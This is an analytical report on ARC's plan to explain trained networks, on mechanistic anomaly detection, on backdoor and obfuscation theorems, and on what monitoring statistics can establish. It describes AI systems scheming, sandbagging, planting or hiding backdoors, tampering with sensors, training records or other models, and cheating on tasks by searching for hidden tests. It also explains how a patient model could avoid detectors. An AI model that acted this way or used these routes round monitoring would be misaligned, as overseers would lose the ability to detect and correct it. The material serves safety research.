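In November 2025, *Competing with sampling* described some progress ARC had made on a very simple trained network. The network has two layers of weights, with a very wide layer of neurons between them. The first layer's weights are random, and training sets only the second layer's weights, so that the network imitates some target function. The inputs are drawn at random from a bell curve.

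Cumulant propagation isn't expected to work even here, because the trained weights may make complicated relationships larger than simple ones. ARC instead looks at the network's final sum, before the last non-linear function, and approximates it with a polynomial in the inputs. It arranges the polynomial's coefficients in tables, one for each degree. With 100 inputs, the table for degree two has 100 × 100 entries, and the table for degree three has a million. The method then has two steps:

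1. The explanation supplies the tables. It has enough room for them as long as the estimator is competing with fewer samples than there are neurons in the wide layer. ARC believes that an explaining algorithm could learn the tables during training.
2. The estimator uses the tables to calculate the mean, variance and higher cumulants of the final sum, and from these the network's average output. Each cumulant is an infinite series of terms, so the estimator has to find the ones that matter.

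ARC had not finished the second step. If the middle layer is enormously wider than the input, the estimator can add up enough terms by brute force in the time allowed. If the layer is merely large, the estimator needs a quick way to identify negligible terms, which ARC was still working on. Even a complete solution might be slower than sampling, and it would cover only one trained layer in a shallow network.

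The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped to publish its 2025 results within months, and it has since published those on random networks and random products. In November 2026, the newest post on ARC's blog was Winer's from June, and the blog listed no further results on trained networks.

### Facts that have no explanation inside the model

Matolcsi worked at ARC until January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plans. His greatest worry was about models that learn from real data:

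1. ARC hopes to find an explanation for anything a network does.
2. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama". The reasons for this lie in American political history, and the network doesn't contain them.
3. An explanation of GPT-2 therefore has to accept some facts without explaining them. These are empirical regularities.
4. "The model behaves well whenever someone asks it to" also looks like a regularity in the data.
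5. Unless something separates these two cases, an explanation could accept the model's good behaviour as a plain fact, and it would then reveal nothing about deceptive alignment.

One ARC researcher first replied that a well-developed theory of explanations would be useful even without a solution to this problem. After further discussion, he conceded that no realistic application could avoid it, because any model that might be dangerous will have learned from real data.

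Christiano answered in 2026, after his return to ARC. He agreed that the earlier plan had been worrying. In 2025, ARC expected to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. If an explanation can assume this, it's hard to say why it can't also assume that the model tells the truth. ARC now intends to explain everything that follows from a computation. The value of a queen follows from the rules of chess and the way the players choose moves, so an estimator should be able to calculate how much losing the queen reduces a particular model's chances against a particular opponent. ARC expects this estimate to be more accurate than one made by playing out a set of games and counting the results.

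Only facts about an unknown source of data, such as what people type into a chatbot, may come from observation. Winer treats the model differently because training has optimised its weights to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them. Nature hasn't been optimised in this way, so he considers it safe to learn about nature from samples, except in cases of data poisoning, where someone plants misleading examples.

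Combining observation with deduction can give a more accurate estimate than observation alone. Suppose the input is a number from a bell curve with a known standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, which is actually 1. The model squares the number, so its average output is 2. Someone with 100 sample inputs could square them all and take the average, with a typical error of about 0.24. Or they could use the samples only to estimate the mean input, then deduce the average output by squaring that estimate and adding 1, which reduces the typical error to about 0.20.

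Christiano also thinks that a preference for simple facts would keep good behaviour from being treated as a fact about the data. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, specifying the pair "Barack" and "Obama" takes about 31 bits. The statement "model *M* always behaves well" is about as complicated as *M* itself, because it includes *M*. The data could in principle come from a process that discards every case in which *M* would misbehave, but no sensible learning method would adopt that hypothesis when simpler ones were available.

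This reply is convincing for a chess program, where the rules are known and everything else is computation. It's less clear how to apply it to a language model, which stores knowledge of the world and the algorithms for using it in the same weights. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could easily separate the two. Christiano says the distinction is now conceptually clear but real work remains, and ARC has not tested its approach. He wants to explain networks in purely computational settings first, because he expects that to be the harder part.

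### Deciding what to explain

An explanation with a limited size and computing budget can't cover everything. In 2025, ARC planned to give each candidate explanation a score and let an optimiser improve the score until the budget ran out. Matolcsi argued that nothing ensured the optimiser would get to explaining any scheming by the model before then.

He imagined a model that knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but doesn't know that gravity causes both. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. A score that rewards this could lead the optimiser to spend its budget on rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model never used. Without that reward, though, the optimiser might have no reason to break "the model behaves well in tests" down into "the model wants power" and "behaving well in tests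 helps it get power". ARC considered explaining only what the model itself understands, but Matolcsi wasn't sure this meant anything, particularly for a tiny network that picks out the second-largest number.

Another proposal was to start with a catastrophe detector and work backwards to the parts of the model that affect its output. This would focus the optimiser on dangerous behaviour, but Matolcsi said that ARC had no plan for tracing the output back through the detector.

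One defender of ARC's plan replied that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. A language model learns to memorise that "Obama" follows "Barack", but to derive the fact that apples and pears fall from something more general, without being told to treat them differently. The network divides up its capacity in whatever way lowers the error, and a good enough score for explanations might lead them to divide up theirs just as well. Matolcsi still didn't see how, because training favours whatever helps the model perform, whereas the explanation has to cover scheming even if scheming doesn't improve performance or make the model simpler. It also has to avoid spending effort on other things that don't improve performance.

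Christiano's 2026 answer changes the design so that the explanation doesn't have to choose. Instead of a single estimator *G*(*X* | *π*), ARC now imagines a family of them,

*G*<sub>*m*</sub>(*X* | *π*),

where *m* is the computing budget for estimating *X* from the explanation *π*. If *X* comes from a random network, *π* can be empty, and the estimate improves as *m* grows. If *X* comes from a trained network, *π* has to describe all the structure that training put there. For a model with a trillion weights, ARC hopes for one explanation with roughly a trillion parameters that helps to answer any typical question about the model.

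The many details with no structure behind them don't go into *π*. The estimator works them out by using more of its budget, as it did with the 1,024 combinations of bits in Neyman's circuit.

Under this design, the explanation should cover scheming because scheming is part of what the model learned. Christiano gives the example of a chess model that sometimes decides not to play well. The explanation would include whatever makes trying lead to winning, so the model's estimated chance of winning a particular game would be lower when it wasn't trying. This would happen even though the explanation would never contain the statement "the model isn't trying". For a takeover attempt, people could ask how likely an investigation of the incident would be to find something horribly wrong. Christiano expects that probability to spike when the attempt begins, unless the model could also hide the evidence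 from the investigators.

The new design answers Matolcsi's objection by requiring ARC to find all of a model's structure, so ARC no longer needs to find the dangerous part. Christiano acknowledges that this makes the plan look a lot more ambitious and moves the difficulty to an earlier stage. The resulting explanation is also only meant to cover typical questions. A very specific question that takes *n* bits to state may need another *n* bits of explanation. A question about catastrophe is specific in this way if stating it requires a large catastrophe detector, because the detector would then need to be explained too.

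Nobody can learn every fact about the world, so researchers must also choose which facts about the data to model. Christiano would model roughly the facts the AI has learned. An AI learns by reducing its prediction error, so he thinks that learning everything needed to predict this error would capture at least as much as the AI could have learned. He says this part of the plan has received less attention.

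### Tools, people and other AIs

A model's success often depends on things outside it. It may run code in a Python interpreter, look something up online or get help from a person. Its weights can't contain everything about the internet or human nature, so analyzing the weights alone can't fully explain why it succeeds. When Matolcsi was at ARC, its answer was that the explanation should contain as much information about these things as the model does. He objected that this might explain only why the model *expects* to succeed. ARC agreed that the explanation needed to account for the actual success, but he never understood how it could do so using only the information in the model.

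Christiano replied that the explanation has to include facts about the environment, such as "when I type an expression into the calculator, I get the right answer". An algorithm would learn these facts from observation, using the same flexible kinds of representation as other machine learning. It would learn to predict the intermediate quantities that the explanation needs, such as the calculator's answers. These facts could then serve as premises in the explanation for deducing what the model does with them.

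This works better for calculators than for agents with goals. Matolcsi notes that people constantly explain events by goals. We expect to find food in a shop because the employees are competent and stocking the shelves is their job, even if we know nothing about the deliveries. An explanation of what an AI does among people and other AIs will have to use the same shortcut. But "the guard AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains footage of the diamond equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras. If the AI hires people or builds another AI to do the job, the same ambiguity applies to them. Matolcsi didn't know how much of an explanation could safely take this form.

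Christiano agreed with him that when an AI builds another AI, people and the first AI would both be uncertain whether the new one was aligned. ARC doesn't promise that an aligned AI will succeed at aligning its successors or at any other difficult task. It hopes to give AIs that do research the same alignment methods that it gives human researchers.

That is a large concession if AIs end up doing most of the work. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), Christiano discusses a plan that relies on AIs to work out how to control superintelligence during a period of very rapid AI progress. People could use an explanation of the first model in such a plan to predict how it was likely to behave, but they would need a new explanation for each later model.

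### ARC's chances

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says the plan rests on two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he considers very likely. People who simulate billiard balls or count prime numbers are often surprised by the results, but in essentially every case someone has eventually understood the system well enough to predict roughly what happens. He thinks neural networks differ from these systems only in being far more complex.

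Matolcsi was less sure. He cited the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC's researchers had not found a simple heuristic argument for it. Their principle committed them to believing that either the conjecture was false or everyone had missed the reason it was true.

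Christiano's second bet is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon itself. Mathematicians both discover and explain surprising patterns by hand. Gradient descent, the standard training method, discovers far more complicated patterns, so perhaps it could find explanations for them too. Christiano thinks this is less likely than not. The history of mathematics supports his first bet better than his second, because explaining a pattern can take far more work than noticing it, as with Chebyshev's observation about primes.

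Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. To achieve them, ARC would have to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the method to real-world data, and answer questions about a model's behaviour that researchers can't answer by sampling. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent of its current level, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

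Matolcsi reported in 2025 that people at ARC usually gave its ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success. He put the chance at about zero, though he thought the research might still produce some useful technique. He said he would be extremely impressed if ARC found one method that explained several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and would then have some hope for realistic models. ARC has not yet published such a method. When Christiano replied to the objections in 2026, Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond, so his estimate doesn't take the new design into account.

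Christiano thinks the new design is specific enough that, if ARC's approach is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. He told Patel in November 2026 that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow down. On that timetable, ARC might learn that its approach can work but not have time to apply it.

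## When two mechanisms cannot be told apart

Mechanistic anomaly detection needs a computationally efficient way to determine which mechanism produced a particular output. There may not always be one, even given a complete explanation of the trained model. Christiano raised this possibility in 2022, and ARC later proved theorems about a simplified version of the problem.

### Primes and their impostors

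The hardest case Christiano could find, described in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number *n* is prime. It picks a random smaller number *a*, divides *a*<sup>*n*</sup> by *n*, and passes *n* if the remainder is *a*. Every prime passes and almost every other number fails, but a few non-primes, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of *a*.

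The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes the Fermat primality test for every base coprime to it because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. A prime meets the same condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. The two kinds of number therefore pass for different reasons, and the test doesn't compute the factors that would show which reason applies.

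Impostors are so rare that a random number that passes is almost certainly prime. But suppose someone uses the test to search for a prime with an unusual extra property. If few primes have the property and many other numbers do, the search may well return an impostor. Christiano worries that a search for plans could go wrong in the same way. The predictor forecasts good footage both when the diamond is safe and when someone has tampered with the cameras, and it may never compute which is the case. The usual argument that the predictor must "know" about the tampering would then fail, yet the search would still pick the tampering plan. Christiano finds this situation extremely weird, but he resists defining it as something other than an alignment failure, because people could still lose control of the world.

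Mathematicians can still distinguish these composite numbers from primes. When divided by 561, 2<sup>280</sup> leaves a remainder of 1 and 2<sup>140</sup> leaves 67. If 561 were prime, only the remainders 1 and 560 could give 1 when squared, so the 67 proves that it isn't. A standard way of calculating 2<sup>561</sup> for the test produces this 67 as an intermediate result, but only someone who knows this fact about primes can recognise it as evidence.

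So the primes are not a counterexample, and in 2022 Christiano knew of no function that clearly produces the same output by two distinct mechanisms that no known efficient method can tell apart. ARC's "plan A" assumed that no such function exists. He still put only about a 20% chance on some formal version of this claim being both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The claim would cover every possible computation, and the lack of a known counterexample is only weak evidence for it.

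Christiano also pointed out that a way to separate two mechanisms might exist without anyone being able to find it. People had the Fermat test for primality long before they had a reliable test, which came only in the 1970s. An algorithm that automatically upgraded the Fermat test into a reliable one would have to discover something fundamental about primes without being told anything about numbers. He hoped the upgrade might have a short description, such as "randomise these parts of the test", that takes fewer parameters than the test. Finding such a description for primes would have made him noticeably more optimistic.

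### What else would fail

Anomaly detection on its own would fail if the mechanisms were indistinguishable, but switching to another method wouldn't help much. Rewarding a reporter for honest answers is useless if no efficient reporter can tell tampering from success. Interpretability has the same problem, since a researcher can understand every step of the Fermat test and still not know whether a particular number is prime. Debate, in which AIs argue for and against a plan in front of a human judge, would also fail if the best plans came from an opaque predictor of this kind, although the result might be a weaker AI rather than a dangerous one.

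Christiano considers three ways out, all of which need some further fact about tampering:

- People could add so many sensors that faking them all is harder than doing the job. But a successful robot rebellion could erase whatever the sensors had recorded, and he finds it frightening to depend on the defenders always being stronger.
- People could make the sensors good enough that nobody fools them by accident, then look for signs that the AI is *trying* to fool them. This assumes that whatever proposes the plans can tell the two kinds apart even though the predictor can't.
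- People could find a formal definition of what an AI "knows", catch all the tampering it knows about, and check separately that it understands its situation well enough to know.

None of these is a finished proposal, but he thinks the problem might stay manageable in practice for a long time, possibly even with fairly superhuman systems.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

To prove anything, ARC needed a version of the question that didn't depend on defining a mechanism. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, used backdoors, with a game that goes as follows:

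1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function that answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks one input from the distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can read the function's full description and sample more of its answers.

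The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take any two functions that differ on some input and call either one the original, so the defender could do no better than guess.

With unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on how flexible the class of allowed functions is, as measured by its VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of answers. For neural networks, it is roughly similar to the number of weights. The defender's chance of losing is proportional to the VC dimension times *ε*, up to the 50% that guessing would give.

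The defender's winning strategy is to train many new functions, each on its own modest sample of the suspect function's answers, and take their majority vote on the input in question. If the majority answer differs from the suspect function's answer, the defender flags the input. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and *ε* is one in a million. The defender can then train each new function on about 200,000 samples, which have at most a one-in-five chance of including any input where the original and backdoored functions differ. With enough votes, the defender loses at most about 1.5% of games.

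The first implication in ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* looks encouraging, because a deceptive model that misbehaved often enough to escape this defence would also misbehave often in training, which would probably correct it. But the defence works by avoiding a randomly chosen trigger, whereas a deceptive model's trigger depends on its own reasoning about whether it is still in training. A new model trained in much the same way might become deceptive for the same reasons. So although the theorem shows that the information needed for detection exists, its defence probably wouldn't catch a deceptive model.

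A realistic defender also has limited time. In theoretical computer science, "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defender can protect it. But an efficient defender can also protect at least one artificial class of functions that no efficient algorithm can learn.

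Decision trees are a more natural example. In a decision tree, the input goes through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a uniformly random input has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching a leaf 40 or more questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to use a deep leaf, so the defender can run the tree once and flag the input if the path is suspiciously long. This is much quicker than learning the tree. It is also the kind of defence ARC most wants, because it examines how the function reached its answer. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* treats such "mechanistic" defences as the analogue of heuristic explanations.

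Looking for unusual activity inside a function doesn't always work. Thomas Read found two logical formulas that disagree on only one input, the trigger, but in the altered formula every gate receives each possible combination of signals at least an eighth of the time. A defender who checked the gates one by one would find nothing unusual about the trigger. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form reveals the trigger, so the defender needs to find the right description of the computation as well as measure its activity.

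### What obfuscation rules out

An obfuscator turns a program into a scrambled program that always gives the same outputs. *Indistinguishability* obfuscation guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. For example, one program might add up a list of numbers from the top and another from the bottom. Anyone can tell them apart by reading the original code, but after scrambling, even an efficient algorithm that reads every line does essentially no better than guessing. Cryptographers showed in 2021 how to achieve this under well-studied assumptions.

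The two adding programs behave identically but use different mechanisms. A detector that reads only a model's finished weights depends on different mechanisms leaving different traces there, and obfuscation can make those traces impossible to find in a reasonable time. Christiano and colleagues prove that this can defeat the defender in their game, even though the original and backdoored functions give different outputs on the trigger. An efficient defender may do only negligibly better than a coin toss if the functions can be any circuits of reasonable size, assuming that secure obfuscation and one-way functions exist. Such circuits are about as expressive as neural networks. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, so the circuit contains the information needed to detect the backdoor, but extracting it can take too long.

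This weakens Christiano's hope that a backdoor would be much easier to catch during an attack than beforehand. If the model is obfuscated, the defender can have the trigger input, watch the model process it, and still be unable to recognise what changed.

The theorem establishes that *some* circuits defeat every efficient defender, but not that trained networks do. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes backdoors that rely on this kind of obfuscation as far from practical. The attacker in the theorem also chooses the function directly, which many real attackers cannot do.

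*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a weaker attacker, who can affect a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training installs a secret rule this way, the model has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for any efficient defender to learn.

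Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, which had to respond to secret patterns in lists of 16 numbers. When the pattern depended on a single position in the list, the attacker's backdoored models recognised it with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85–93%. When it depended on all 16 numbers in a way that is hard to learn, both stayed at about 50%. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule.

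This result favours the defender only if they have plenty of labelled examples of the trigger, and a defender waiting for a deceptive model's first betrayal has none.

### Watching the model train

ARC accepts that reading finished weights is hopeless in the worst case, which is one reason it plans to build its explanations during training, before any structure can become unreadable. In the obfuscation theorem, the attacker uses a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily identify the trigger. ARC hopes that the record of a model's training could serve as such a key. Winer, writing for ARC, thinks that extracting everything a model has learned would be completely infeasible from the finished model but probably possible from the training process. He accepts as "very loosely correct" a description of this approach as training a second model that is honest by design.

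The comparison with a secret key makes ARC's case look stronger than it is. A key is a short string that the attacker chose for a purpose. Ordinary training leaves only an enormous number of small changes to the weights, and somebody still has to work out what each change contributed. No theorem yet shows that access to a record of these changes makes detection efficient. Studying a version of ARC's game in which the defender can follow the attacker's computation, as ARC suggested in 2024, would be a first step.

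A dishonest trainer can also tamper with training in ways that leave the process looking normal. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that for certain simple learning methods, the trainer can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspection can reveal this, even if the trainer hands over those numbers. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that for one class of deep networks, no inspection can reliably tell tampered weights from honestly trained ones, even with unlimited computing power.

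Both results are about inspecting a model without a suspicious input, so they don't rule out catching the backdoor when someone uses it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a partial defence for that stage, which adds random noise to each input. It works if the defender knows roughly how much an attacker would alter the input. Anyone who relies instead on watching the training has to be sure of the randomness as well as the data and the code. The customer could supply the random numbers, or several parties could generate them together. Proving that a training run followed the rules currently takes considerably more work than the training itself. It is even harder when the customer is paying for the trainer's expertise, because there may be no agreed algorithm to check against.

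ARC's remedy therefore suits a developer that is training its own model and trusts its staff and machines. It is much less useful to a company that downloads a finished model. If the company trains the model further, it can watch the changes it makes but not how the existing structure formed. Anyone with the original code, data and random numbers could repeat the whole training run and watch it, but at the full cost of training. Without those records, the company has only the finished weights, and the worst-case results apply in full. An outside auditor is in the same position unless the developer provides a complete record and some proof that it is genuine.

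Even a perfect record of training might not help with Christiano's original problem. It could reveal a distinction that was once easy to see in the network and later became obscured. But if training arrives directly at something like the Fermat test, the network never distinguishes primes from the composites that pass the test. The record would show how the network developed the test, but the observer would still need a better test to tell those composites from primes.

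### Whether a model would hide its reasoning

The obfuscation theorem needs a very precise construction, which ARC considers rather unlikely to arise from ordinary training. ARC still takes the theorem seriously because a network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. Most trained networks are largely unreadable to researchers, but this is weaker evidence of obfuscation than it seems, since ARC's explanations are meant for algorithms, which may easily find structure that baffles people. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces networks that efficient algorithms can't analyse. Kaneko's experiment is mild evidence that it doesn't, because training failed to learn the rule that would have been hard to recover. However, that result covers rules that the training labels determine, whereas a deceptive model would work out for itself when to misbehave.

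Ordinary training might teach a model to hide things if developers penalised whatever a detector found. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that training against detectors that read a model's internals risks teaching the model to obfuscate its deception. This risk matters for ARC, which wants to train models against its own estimates.

A reader of *Returning to ARC* asked Christiano why a model that games behavioural tests wouldn't learn to game the explanations too. He replied that a penalty based on mechanisms depends on how the model is thinking, which is harder to fake than good behaviour in training. ARC would also have to confirm that its method works on a model that is deliberately trying to score well. His answer holds as long as the explanation stays complete as the model learns. A network with random weights can't scheme, so it has to learn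 to hide its reasoning, and an explanation that has been complete up to that point should include this new ability. If the explanation is already incomplete, the model might learn to hide its reasoning in the unexplained part.

A capable model might also get the powers that the theorems give an attacker. An AI agent that runs training jobs for its developers could directly alter another model's weights or random numbers, and unlike gradient descent, it could do so in order to deceive. ARC's algorithm would then have to treat the other model as the work of an adversary, and the algorithm's record of the training would be reliable only if the agent couldn't change the record too.

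## What the absence of an alarm does not rule out

Suppose researchers overcome these obstacles and build a detector that works on real models. A developer runs it for months, investigates every flag and finds nothing wrong. Whether this shows that the model is safe depends on how much harm the detector misses, and on whether the harm would involve an unusual mechanism at all.

### Flags and misses

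Suppose that 100 out of 10 million episodes are harmful, where an episode is one run of the model on one task. The detector catches 90% of the harmful episodes and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 99,999 | 100,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,899,901 | 9,899,911 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Only about one flag in 1,100 is real. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each flag would need more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. To make half the flags real, developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.0009%. Axelsson (1999) made the same argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* about software that detects break-ins to computer systems. Attacks are so rare that the false alarm rate limits how useful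 the software is.

A 90% catch rate is also optimistic. The best combination that Feng and colleagues tested caught 44.8% of bad conversations at a false alarm rate of 1%. If it did equally well here, it would miss about 55 of the 100 harmful episodes.

An unflagged episode is still less likely to be harmful than a random one, at about 1 in 990,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. A detector that misses a tenth of harmful episodes can't reduce the chance by more than about tenfold, even if it never raises a false alarm.

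### What a million quiet episodes establish

A detector with a false alarm rate of 1% will raise about 10,000 flags over a million episodes. "No alarm" therefore has to mean that people reviewed the flags and confirmed none of them, so the catch rate depends on the reviewers as well as the detector. If the detector flags 90% of harmful episodes and the reviewers recognise only half of those, the overall catch rate is 45%.

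Let *p* be the share of episodes that are harmful, and *s* the share of harmful episodes that the detector and reviewers catch together. If episodes are independent, the probability of getting through *n* of them without a confirmed alarm is (1 − *sp*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of about

*p* = 3/(*sn*).

For a million episodes and a catch rate of 90%, the limit is 3.3 harmful episodes per million. The true rate may be far lower, but at a billion episodes a day, a rate at the limit would mean 3,300 harmful episodes a day.

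Medical researchers use the same formula, without *s*, when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they followed, and for how long. For an AI model, thoroughness corresponds to the catch rate. If the catch rate is 45%, the limit doubles to 6.7 per million, and if it is 1%, the limit is 300 per million.

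The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for patients of a particular age or gender. If only 1,000 of the million episodes gave the model access to a bank's payment system, the limit for those episodes is 3.3 per thousand. The rule gives no limit for episodes that nobody monitored. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists an instance in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored.

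A developer can measure a detector's catch rate only on harm that somebody already knows about. SecurityBrief reported that OpenAI ran a monitor for five months on tens of millions of its internal coding agents' runs. The monitor uses language models rather than mechanistic anomaly detection, but its record illustrates the problem. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations reached the moderate level, many of them deliberate tests by staff. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, which is good evidence that it catches what employees notice. It is much weaker evidence that the monitor would catch scheming, because a capable schemer would try to hide from both the employees and the monitor.

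The formula also assumes that every episode has the same chance of being harmful. Suppose one model misbehaves at random in 10 episodes per million. Over a million episodes, a detector with a 90% catch rate should raise nine real alarms, and the chance of none is about 1 in 8,000. Silence is therefore strong evidence against such a model. Another model misbehaves only when it has control of a company's payments, which hasn't happened yet, so it is certain to produce the same silence. A developer who initially gave this second kind of model a 5% chance has no reason to lower that estimate, and the limit of 3.3 per million doesn't apply once the model has that control.

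For a model that waits for a real opportunity to do serious harm, the number of opportunities matters more than the number of episodes. If only 20 of the million episodes offered one, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 15% per opportunity. If the developer staged those 20 opportunities and the model could tell, they provide no limit.

A model could avoid detection even without recognising tests. ARC points out that an AI usually spends more time in use than in training, so it could act harmfully at random with some small, constant probability. If that probability were one in 10 million, a million test episodes would pass without an alarm about 91% of the time, but a billion episodes in use would include about 100 harmful ones. The limit of 3.3 per million is correct in this case, but it is too high to rule out this behaviour.

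METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible (METR, 2026). It would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are evidence that the model does not misbehave often or impatiently, but they are hardly any evidence that it is not waiting for a chance to misbehave.

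Misses that share a cause are a separate problem. A catch rate of 90% could mean that every harmful episode has a 90% chance of raising an alarm, or that the detector always catches nine of the ten kinds of harm in the test and never catches the tenth. In the second case, the tenth kind could be happening constantly throughout a million episodes without an alarm. For example, a detector would consistently miss an obfuscated mechanism that no efficient algorithm can recognise.

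Adding a detector helps only if it catches harmful episodes that the others miss. Two detectors that each miss 10% of harmful episodes would together miss 1% if their misses were independent, but 10% if they missed the same episodes. In EleutherAI's experiments, the results of some supposedly different activation detectors had a correlation of 0.99.

### Harm from the usual mechanism

Even a perfect detector, one that flags every output produced by an unusual mechanism and no others, would raise no alarm for many kinds of harm.

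The trusted set defines what is normal, so a bad mechanism that is common there will not be flagged. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's summary of the report, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, such as searching for hidden test cases. If a developer used successful runs like these as the trusted set, Christiano's procedure would need an ε above 0.16 to flag cheating, and might then also flag honest methods that account for up to 16% of the successes.

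Removing the cheating from the trusted set would require recognising it, and 5 of the 44 misalignment incidents METR analysed involved actions that could fool users even on closer review. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, David Matolcsi thinks it is probably impossible to collect a trusted set that is both diverse enough to be useful and free of misaligned behaviour.

Training can also reward the wrong thing, so that the model's normal mechanism is itself the fault. A company might train a customer service model to get complaints closed, and the model might learn to wear customers down until they give up. Every case in the trusted set ends with a closed complaint, which the company counts as a success, and the model closes new complaints in the same way. A schemer that acts for its usual reason is a more dangerous version of this. Developers do make mistakes of this general kind. Mowshowitz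 also lists direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production training run at Anthropic.

Some harm builds up from steps that are each normal. Winer, writing for ARC, gives the example of chemical compounds that make refrigerators work better but ruin the ozone layer. An engineering assistant might recommend such a compound for one refrigerator after another. Each recommendation comes from the same search for a good coolant that produced the trusted recommendations, and no single refrigerator does measurable damage, so there is no one episode that the detector should flag.

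Updating the trusted set can also hide gradual change. Suppose a detector flags anything more than three standard deviations from the average trusted case, and each month the developer recalculates that average from recent unflagged cases. If the model's behaviour shifts by one standard deviation a month in the same direction, after a year its typical output will be 12 standard deviations from where it started without ever having been flagged.

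The absence of an alarm does not rule out harm by the people in charge of the model. An interior ministry might use a model to find fugitives by searching phone records and camera footage. The minister might then tell it to find the organisers of a peaceful protest. The model would match faces and phone numbers just as it did before, so the detector would have nothing to flag. Even if it raised an alarm, the alarm would go to the ministry, which also chose the trusted set.

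Finally, systems that each work normally can do harm together. Suppose 50 investment funds use models that sell shares whenever the market falls by 1%, and each fund's sale pushes the market down by another 0.1%. One fund can do this safely, and its trusted set consists of days when it did so. If all 50 sell at once, they push the market down by 5%, which sets off more sales. Each fund's detector raises no alarm, because the decision to sell is an ordinary one for that fund. No single model contains the fault, so even a complete explanation of one model wouldn't reveal the crash unless it also described the other funds.

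### What low probability estimation would cover

Low probability estimation doesn't use the model's usual mechanism as its standard, so in principle it can count harm that is completely normal for the model. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) starts from a yes-or-no property of the output and a formally specified distribution of inputs. Somebody has to supply both, and Hilton takes them as given when he explains the method. The property and distribution have to meet different requirements in each of the five cases.

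| Harm | What the catastrophe detector must recognise | What the input distribution must include |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating in the trusted set | Cheating that looks like honest work | Tasks on which the model cheats |
| Wearing customers down | Customers who gave up, and not just closed complaints | Ordinary complaints |
| Damage to the ozone layer | The combined effect of many recommendations | Long series of requests |
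| The search for protesters | That the order is illegitimate | Orders from the people in charge |
| The market crash | A fall in the whole market | The behaviour of the other 49 models |

Cheating is the easiest of these to cover, if the catastrophe detector can detect it. ARC plans to add each fact to the explanation as the model learns it. This could also cover damage to the ozone layer, but only if the model has learned about the damage and the catastrophe detector adds up the effects of many recommendations.

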